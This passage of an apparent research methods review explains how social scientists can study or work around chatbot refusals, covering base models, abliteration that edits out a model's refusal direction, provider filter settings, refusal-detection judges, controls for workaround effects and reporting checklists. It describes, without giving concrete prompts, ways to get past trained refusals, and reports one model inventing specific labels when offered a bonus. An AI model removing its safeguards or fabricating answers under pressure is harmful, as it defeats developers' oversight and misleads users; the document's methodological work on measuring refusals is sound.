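| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were clearly better at answering as respondents, while chat-trained models were usually better at predicting the share of people who would give each answer. When answering as respondents, the chat-trained models kept giving much the same answer, and they roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. A political scientist who used them as stand-ins for voters would probably overestimate how divided the country is. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size.

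But even the base models did little better than predicting equal shares for every option, which gives an average error of 0.271. They did much better on a second measure that gives credit for neighbouring answers, so their mistakes tended to be small.

Other work suggests that chat training harms simulations most where people disagree. *SimBench* (2025) found that chat training improved simulations of human answers on questions with broad consensus and worsened them on the most divisive questions. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulations, reports that safety-tuned models often suppress partisan conflict and drift into polite agreement. A researcher who simulates political arguments therefore has good reason to try a base model.

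These studies compare models with people. Base models are harder to use for finding out what a deployed chatbot would say without its restrictions, because the training that turns a base model into a chatbot changes far more than refusals. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, the chat-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, on a subject that models seldom refuse to discuss. If a base model gives a hostile answer where the chatbot refuses, the chatbot might not give that answer even without its restrictions. The comparison is also impossible for the leading commercial models, whose developers don't release base versions.

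Base models also take more work to use. They continue a text and don't reliably follow instructions, so Grief-Albert and colleagues had to present the survey to them as an interview transcript, while they instructed the chat-trained models to play a participant. Part of the difference between the base and chat-trained models may therefore come from the format.

### Models altered to refuse less

Many "uncensored" open-weight models are finished chatbots that someone has altered. A common method, abliteration, finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the parameters to remove it. The altered model still follows instructions, so it is easier to use than a base model. It would also be a good substitute for the original if the alteration removed only the refusals.

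The independent researcher Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this on a task that never causes refusals. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and an abliterated version of each read the same briefings about 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. Each model made every prediction five times for each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Since the original models refused nothing, any difference between them and their abliterated versions had to be a side effect.

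The altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Gemma's stated confidence fell by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. Because the side effects differ between models, a researcher can't measure them in one model and subtract them from another's results.

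The shift was fairly even within each model. For Gemma it was 14.3 points for large companies and 11.1 for mid-sized ones, and for Qwen it was 5.7 and 8.2. If this held for other subjects, a comparison between two groups might still be accurate even when the alteration makes both levels wrong. But share prices are very different from the subjects that models refuse, and the alteration is most likely to have uneven effects on those subjects. Kamal and colleagues found that even neutral further training shifted models' political scores, which is another reason for caution.

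Versions that enthusiasts publish online can also have hidden faults. Fafuła found that the altered Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, and had to discard and re-collect a full set of results. An earlier pilot had compared two versions compressed by different methods, and the clean comparison did not reproduce its main finding.

A model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained a DeepSeek model to remove Chinese political censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the retrained model discussed the censored topics, but refused some of them again after it was compressed to run on smaller machines. In Pan and Xu's audit, an "uncensored" Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate of the five American models, though that was only 2.8%.

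An altered model is a reasonable choice for someone who codes interviews or labels posts, as long as human coders check a sample of its output. Its answers are much weaker evidence of what the original model would have said. If a commercial model's parameters are secret, nobody outside the company can make an altered version, so the researcher would have to generalise from a different model.

### Settings and access from providers

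Some providers let customers loosen restrictions openly. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services add content filters to the models they host, and the Oversight Board switched these off for its audit. No responses were marked as blocked by a filter, yet the models still refused a third of the requests for criticism of restrictive governments. Changing such a setting is free, but it removes only the added filters and leaves the trained refusals in place.

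Filter settings can still help a researcher trace where refusals come from. Noels and colleagues ran their questions on Gemini with nearly all its filters off and again with the default filters, and got far more error messages with the defaults. However, they used a different version of Gemini for each run, so some of the difference may come from the models. A better test would use the same model and change only the filter settings. One Gemini filter, for what Google calls core harms, can't be switched off.

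Researchers need the provider's approval to have stronger restrictions lifted, and as of late 2026 approval is mainly available to specialists in a few technical fields. Anthropic has programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The life sciences programme could help a biologist who works on protein design, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused many harmless protein questions in RefusalBench. Scholars of hate speech, political violence or propaganda would have to seek individual authorisation.

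Approved access takes time, and the company decides who gets it. The results also apply to a version of the model that the public doesn't use. If a biologist finds that Claude answers 95% of protein questions with adjusted safeguards, that figure can't be used to predict the rate for a student with an ordinary account. This difference matters little to researchers who only need the task done, so they have the most to gain from approved access.

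### Human coders and human-written text

Researchers who use a model only as a tool can go back to doing the work by hand. At the pace of the Maryland team's three coders, coding 1,000 interviews would take about 1,700 hours of reading accounts of shootings.

Having people code only the passages the model refuses is cheaper, but it can introduce a new error. Suppose a model codes 600 passages for talk of retaliation and refuses another 400 that are more graphic, which people then code. The theme appears in 30% of both sets, but the model detects only two-thirds of the cases. The results will show the theme in 20% of the milder passages and 30% of the graphic ones, and the researcher may conclude that men with more violent experiences talk more about revenge. If the coders also check 100 of the passages the model accepted, they will find the theme in about 30, compared with the model's 20,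 and the researcher can see that the difference comes from who did the coding.

People don't always agree with each other either, and how much they disagree depends on the task. The Oversight Board's reviewers agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was a refusal (0.964 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sorting free-text opinions into survey answers is harder, and when Grief-Albert and colleagues compared an expert's choices with a model's, agreement was 0.66 on a similar scale.

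Sometimes the text a researcher wants a model to write already exists. Yadav and colleagues used a collection of about 122,000 tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. Someone studying suppressed or hostile political speech could analyse posts like these and avoid both refusals and doubts about whether a model's hostility is realistic. Training a hate-speech detector on real posts also avoids Anthropic's restriction on training other models with Claude's output.

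Collections like this have their own selection bias, because they contain only the posts that a platform or a government noticed and chose to act on. They can't show how common such speech is. Existing data also goes out of date. The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, and a survey covers only the questions that were asked at the time. But where a suitable survey exists, it is usually better than a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the Pew results better than any other model in the study, but its average error of 0.142 still put about one respondent in seven under the wrong answer.

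Researchers can use text written by people as a standard of comparison, though it can't show what a model would say. Ferrara and colleagues could measure how much GPT-4o-mini softened its paraphrases only because they had the original sentences.

### Matching the alternative to the aim

| Alternative | Analysing sensitive material | Finding out what a model would say | Studying the restrictions |
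|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of refusals and omissions | Shows which material is missing but doesn't replace it | Suits questions about the product's normal behaviour, where a refusal counts as a result | The best choice, provided that it also looks for deflections and omissions |
| Base model | Possible, but it follows instructions poorly | Shows what the model was like before chat training, which is different from the chatbot without refusals | Helps show what later training changed, if both versions are public |
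| Model altered to refuse less | Useful if people check a sample of its work | Weak evidence, because the alteration changes other behaviour too | Shows which refusals the alteration removes in that model |
| Provider settings and approved access | Useful where the provider offers them, though approval programmes cover few fields | Describes the adjusted version only | Changing one filter at a time can separate blocks from trained refusals |
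| Human coders and human-written text | The most dependable choice for small projects, and a necessary check on large ones | No direct evidence, but a standard of comparison | Needed to check that the study has identified refusals correctly |

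## How should a study that uses workarounds be designed and reported?

Some researchers will still need a workaround after considering the alternatives, for instance because the commercial model they study has no unrestricted version. How far anyone can trust their results depends largely on decisions they make before seeing any output.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers should first define the quantity they want to measure, because that determines what a refusal means. "How biased is the model against group B?" is too vague. "The share of hostile answers to these 500 English questions about group B, sent through the API without a system prompt" is better, but researchers must also specify in the plan whether refusals count in the total. If they do, the study doesn't need a workaround.

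Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the prompts, the workaround, the scoring method and the rule for retrying, ideally filing them in a dated plan called a preregistration. A workable rule is to send every prompt five times without the workaround and five times with it, each time in a new conversation, and to use all the responses. Many people instead reword a refused prompt until the model answers, which gives refused prompts more attempts and wordings than the others and lets the researcher stop at an answer that looks right.

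Researchers need to know whether a workaround works before they commit to it, so the plan should include a pilot on separate prompts. Wang and Song (2026) kept exploration separate from the main test in *When the Text Is Silent*, a study of whether models label a text from what it says or from what they already know about a famous name in it. Before collecting data, they divided 995 famous people into a set of 300 for exploration and a set of 695 for confirmation. After exploring the first set, they wrote down ten predictions per model, locked the analysis plan, and archived a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They then tested the predictions once on the second set.

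One result shows why the second set was useful. In the first set, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated a job applicant's leadership 0.36 points higher on a ten-point scale when the applicant had a famous name. In the second set, the increase was 0.15 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

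*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how much freedom researchers have without a fixed plan. It uses "LLM hacking" to mean choices of model, prompt or settings that lead, intentionally or not, to a wrong conclusion. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. It then used the labels to test whether two groups of texts differed, treating the conclusions from human labels as correct.

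For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%. With only the seven best models, researchers could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

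Trying many combinations makes a striking result more likely, as in red-teaming. Testing eighteen models with five prompts each gives 90 combinations, enough to make at least one false positive almost certain if the tests were independent. A researcher who tries many workarounds and reports the most striking result is also more likely to report a false positive.

The error rates for researchers who aren't searching for a result are more worrying. A combination picked at random led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These figures average two kinds of error. GPT-4o's labels produced a difference in 26% of the cases where none existed, and missed or reversed 36% of real differences. Errors were most common when a result was near the significance threshold.

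The study recommends that researchers preregister every combination and report the results of all of them. That makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it doesn't protect against an error the models share, which can make a wrong result look reliable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) describe such a case in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. According to human labels, Republican legislators' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. Ten combinations of model and prompt, some of them using GPT-5.5-mini, all gave the opposite result, and eight of the differences were statistically significant.

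People have to code a random sample of the texts to catch this. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used such samples to correct the ten estimates with a method called design-based supervised learning, which brought each to within about 0.02 of the result from human labels. The correction fails if the researcher codes only the easiest or most ambiguous texts. It also makes the estimates less precise. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that corrections of this kind reduced false positives but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. These corrections can fix errors in deciding whether an answer is hostile, which people can judge, but they can't show whether the model would have given that answer without the workaround.

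### Plain prompts first, and a record of every attempt

Researchers should send the model every prompt in its plain form, including those they expect it to refuse, before trying any workaround. This plain run gives the refusal rate and the answers needed for the control described below.

One run isn't enough. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat a single run as one draw from a distribution of possible results. They recommend repeating the task with the same model and prompt, then reporting both the average and the spread. In a study of refusals, repeated runs also help distinguish prompts that a model always refuses from those it refuses only sometimes.

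The log should contain the exact text sent, the system prompt, the settings, the date and time, the model version that the API returned, the full response and the stop code. It should also keep any field that names a classifier or a substitute model, since the researcher can't reconstruct this later. The log should include failed attempts and any versions of the workaround that the researcher abandoned during the pilot, so that readers can tell how many were tried before the reported one.

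### Coding answers, partial answers and refusals

The most useful scheme for coding responses comes from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Coders first decide whether a response delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. They ignore what the response announces, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or promise an answer and give none. If the response delivers nothing, coders record whether it gives no reason or cites a lack of ability, the developer's rules or something wrong with the request itself. They then note whether the refusal is explicit and whether it includes features such as an apology or an alternative. Two coders agreed on the first two steps for all 100 responses they coded.

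The study applied the scheme to 3,200 responses that 16 models gave to harmful prompts. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4%, and refused in 77%. The other 2% were API errors indicating that a filter had blocked the text, and these need a separate code. In 39% of the refusals, the model gave substantial information on a safer topic than the one the user had asked about. A coder working quickly could easily mistake such a response for an answer to the original question.

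The scheme is less suited to softened answers. A paraphrase that replaces a slur with a polite word would probably count as full compliance, because it completes the task. Researchers who care about tone need a separate code for softening and a text to compare the response with, such as the original sentence.

Large studies can't rely on people to label every response, so most use a list of refusal phrases or a judge model. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared both methods with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) did the same with responses to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only sounded unsafe. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested a panel of judge models, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested pairs of judges on responses chosen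 to be difficult.

| Method | Source | Agreement with human labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% of 200 | Missed 41 of 94 refusals, with 4 false alarms |
| List of phrases | Joad and colleagues | 90.0% of 401 | Not broken down |
| Judge model trained on refusals | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 90.0% of 200 | Missed 7 of 94 refusals, with 13 false alarms |
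| Trained classifier | Joad and colleagues | 96.3% of 401 | Not broken down |
| Panel of judge models | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 45 of 50 | All 5 were false alarms |
| Two judge models that agree | *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | 81 of 89 | 7 of 8 were false alarms |
| GPT-5.5 with the 2026 taxonomy | *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 95 of 100, on three categories | Not broken down |

Phrase lists mainly miss refusals, while judge models tend to label other responses as refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the true refusal rate was 47%, but the phrase list would have given 28.5% and the judge model 50%.

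Phrase lists also go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A list built around "I'm sorry" would miss most refusals by the newer models. Even a current list can fail to match a refusal because of a curved apostrophe.

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can rearrange the earlier formula for a judge's measured rate to correct the refusal rate it reports:

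true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of refusals caught − false-alarm rate).

The judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* labeled 92.6% of refusals and 12.3% of other responses as refusals. If it reported a refusal rate of 20%, the true rate would be (0.20 − 0.123) / (0.926 − 0.123), or about 10%, and about half of the reported refusals would be false alarms. Judges with this pattern of errors distort low refusal rates the most, and successful workarounds produce low refusal rates.

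The correction only works if the error rates fit the responses in the study, and error rates can differ greatly between models. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa and used a small judge model to find refusals. People checked 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found a real answer in 136 (27.2%). Often the model had said that it lacked data but then given an estimate. Correcting the labels reduced the average gap in refusal rates between sensitive and harmless questions only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but for FANAR, a small Arabic model that tends to ramble, the gap fell from 20.5 points to 1.9.

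Classifiers that check whether text is safe are a poor substitute for a judge trained on refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that two such classifiers reached only about 40% agreement with people, while judges trained on human labels exceeded 80%. Judge models can also have content restrictions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge refused to classify 0.5% of the responses. People have to code the responses that a judge refuses to classify.

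People also have trouble classifying partial answers. Joad and colleagues' three coders agreed with each other on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, and the table's figures for their study cover only the 401 responses on which all three agreed. Over all 450 responses, the classifier's agreement with the majority fell to 89.5%, which implies that it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed ones. Many of the disputed responses offered partial help. For example, one declined to give specific advice on bed bugs and then provided general information. A study should therefore report partial answers separately and calculate its main result twice, counting them once as answers and once as refusals.

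A sensible approach is to have a judge model code every response and people code a random sample from each condition, with and without the workaround. The sample has to cover both conditions because a workaround can change the style of a response, which can change the judge's error rate. In the door-in-the-face study, the human coder saw neither the model's name nor the judge's verdict. In a workaround study, coders should also see the plain version of each request instead of the one sent, so that they don't know which condition they are coding.

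### The control on plainly answered prompts

In the earlier example with groups A and B, half of the recovered answers were hostile, and the workaround may have produced some of that hostility. The researcher can't check this with the refused prompts, because there are no plain answers to compare with the recovered ones. But the researcher can also apply the workaround to the prompts that the model answered plainly and see how much the answers change.

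The model answered 700 of the 1,000 prompts plainly, and 10% of those answers were hostile. Suppose the workaround raises this to 30%. It has added 20 percentage points, so the researcher subtracts 20 points from the 50% rate among the recovered answers, which leaves 30%. The pooled rates become

group A: (45 + 0.30 × 40) / 490 = 57/490 = 11.6%

group B: (25 + 0.30 × 100) / 350 = 55/350 = 15.7%.

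Without the correction, the rates were 13.3% and 21.4%, so the correction halves the gap between the groups, from 8.2 points to 4.1. It doesn't help with the prompts that never got an answer, and with those included, the rate for B could still be anything from 11% to 41%.

The subtraction is valid only if the workaround shifts answers to refused prompts by the same amount as answers to the others. No one can test this, because it would require answers to the refused prompts given without the workaround. The workaround might have a stronger effect on the most sensitive subjects, or a weaker one if those prompts would have drawn hostile answers anyway.

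"The same amount" can be measured in percentage points or in odds. A rise from 10% to 30% adds 20 points and multiplies the odds of a hostile answer by about 3.9, from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7. If the researcher divides the odds among the recovered answers by 3.9, their hostile share falls from 50% to about 21%, and the pooled rates become 10.9% and 13.0%. The control fits both versions equally well, so a careful study reports both.

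Two checks can make the assumption more or less believable. The researcher can measure the shift for each group separately, since a single average would be misleading if the workaround adds 10 points for A and 30 for B. The researcher can also measure the shift on prompts that the model refuses only some of the time. These have plain answers, and they probably resemble the always-refused prompts more than the always-answered ones do. If the shift grows with the share of attempts refused, it is probably larger still for prompts the model always refuses.

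Wang and Song's experiment used similar logic. Some of their texts said nothing about a person's occupation, so the correct label was "cannot determine". Under ordinary instructions, when these texts named a famous person, GPT-5.6 Luna gave that person's real occupation in 17.0% of cases. It never did so when the same text contained an invented name. Adding pressure to answer, in the form of one sentence that promised a bonus for every specific label, widened this gap by 12.4 points.

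When Luna was offered the bonus, 97.5% of the labels it supplied were true of the famous person, so nearly all of them would have passed a check against outside facts. The sentence offering the bonus had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher therefore has to run the control on the model under study, rather than rely on results from another model.

### How many prompts the control needs

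The number of prompts depends on the size of the shift that the researcher wants to detect. A standard formula for comparing two percentages is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average, and n is the number of prompts in each arm, meaning with and without the workaround. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a shift that really exists. A rise from 10% to 30% takes about 62 prompts per arm, while a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700. The formula assumes different prompts in each arm. Sending the same prompts both ways usually requires fewer.

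Detecting a shift takes less data than measuring it precisely enough to subtract. With 62 prompts per arm, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point shift is about 14 points either way, and B's corrected rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 20%. Using 250 prompts per arm would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but would require every prompt about B that the model answered plainly.

The researcher should compare the workaround run with a second run of the plain prompts, mixing the two in random order over the same days. Otherwise, a change in the model between runs could look like an effect of the workaround. The researcher should also count the prompts that the model answers without the workaround but refuses with it, since added text sometimes causes refusals.

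### Models and filters that change without notice

A model's name does not reliably identify the version that is running. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine AI companies in *Silent Updates*. One name in DeepSeek's API, "deepseek-chat", covered ten releases in 19 months. All nine companies also offer more specific version names, which are safer to use. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one described in the company's safety report, and none ties its content policy to a particular version. A company can therefore change a filter without changing the version name, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier for Fable 5. Chat websites are worse for research because no company with both a website and an API discloses the exact version behind the website.

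*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that unannounced changes are fairly common. It monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which programs reach a model) every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or about 15%. The method can't show what changed, and two of the companies contacted declined to share details. Open-weight models on other companies' servers were affected too, so only a copy on the researcher's own machine is sure to stay the same.

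A change can also be sudden. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same prediction task over 18 months, and one update in November 2024 shifted their accuracy sharply within a day. A study that collects data over several weeks can detect such changes by repeating a small fixed set of plain prompts every day. If the refusal rate on that set jumps, the researcher can analyse the data from before and after the jump separately.

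Companies also retire models, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody can then replicate the research done on them. Saved responses at least allow others to recode the data and check the analysis. When a model is still available, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider a replication successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, since identical outputs are too much to expect. They cite earlier work in which a locally installed Llama model varied less between runs than human coders did, while commercial models varied more.

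### Sharing prompts that are unsafe to publish

Other researchers also need a study's prompts, including the workaround, to repeat the measurement or run the control on a newer model. The researcher can print harmless clarifications in full, but general techniques for getting past refusals need another solution.

One possible compromise is for the researcher to deposit the exact prompts with an archive that shares them only with qualified people who agree not to pass them on. The published paper still contains the plain prompts, the results of the control and a description of the workaround's main features, such as whether it assigns a role or forbids neutral answers. It can also include a hash of the deposited file, so that anyone who later gets access can confirm that the prompts are the originals. Abraham and Bucknall suggest giving qualified outsiders similar access to unpublished test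 prompts, but their aim is to make it harder for companies to tune their models to a known test.

Sharing the prompts only with qualified researchers has drawbacks. Someone has to decide who is qualified, and may turn away students or researchers at little-known institutions. The prompts may also leak. If the researcher reports the workaround to the developer, as a red team would, the developer may fix the weakness, and the prompts will then fail on the current model.

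Even so, controlled sharing is much better than secrecy, because it lets at least one independent team rerun the study. A journal could require that rerun before publication, while the model version is still available. Readers without access would still have to trust that team, so the arrangement suits the few workarounds that are really dangerous but is a poor default for the rest.

### A reporting checklist

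General checklists already exist for research with language models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces one of them, GUIDE-LLM, which is meant for the behavioural and social sciences. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version, with entries for the model's identity, access dates, settings, conversation history and validation. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar list inspired by CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials. A study that uses a workaround should also report:

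1. the target quantity, and whether a refusal counts as a result or as missing data
2. the date of the plan, any later changes to it, and which prompts served only for the pilot
3. every plain prompt and workaround, or the terms on which other researchers can obtain them
4. the number of attempts per prompt in each condition, and every combination of model and wording tried
5. the model version, host, system prompt, filter settings and dates, with any sign of a change during the study
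6. the number of answers, partial answers, refusals and filter blocks for each group, with and without the workaround
7. the method for detecting refusals, and its error rates on a random sample coded by people
8. the results of the control on plainly answered prompts, for each group
9. the main result from plain answers alone, with recovered answers added, and after correction, along with the limits set by prompts that never got an answer
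10. the place where others can find the full responses.
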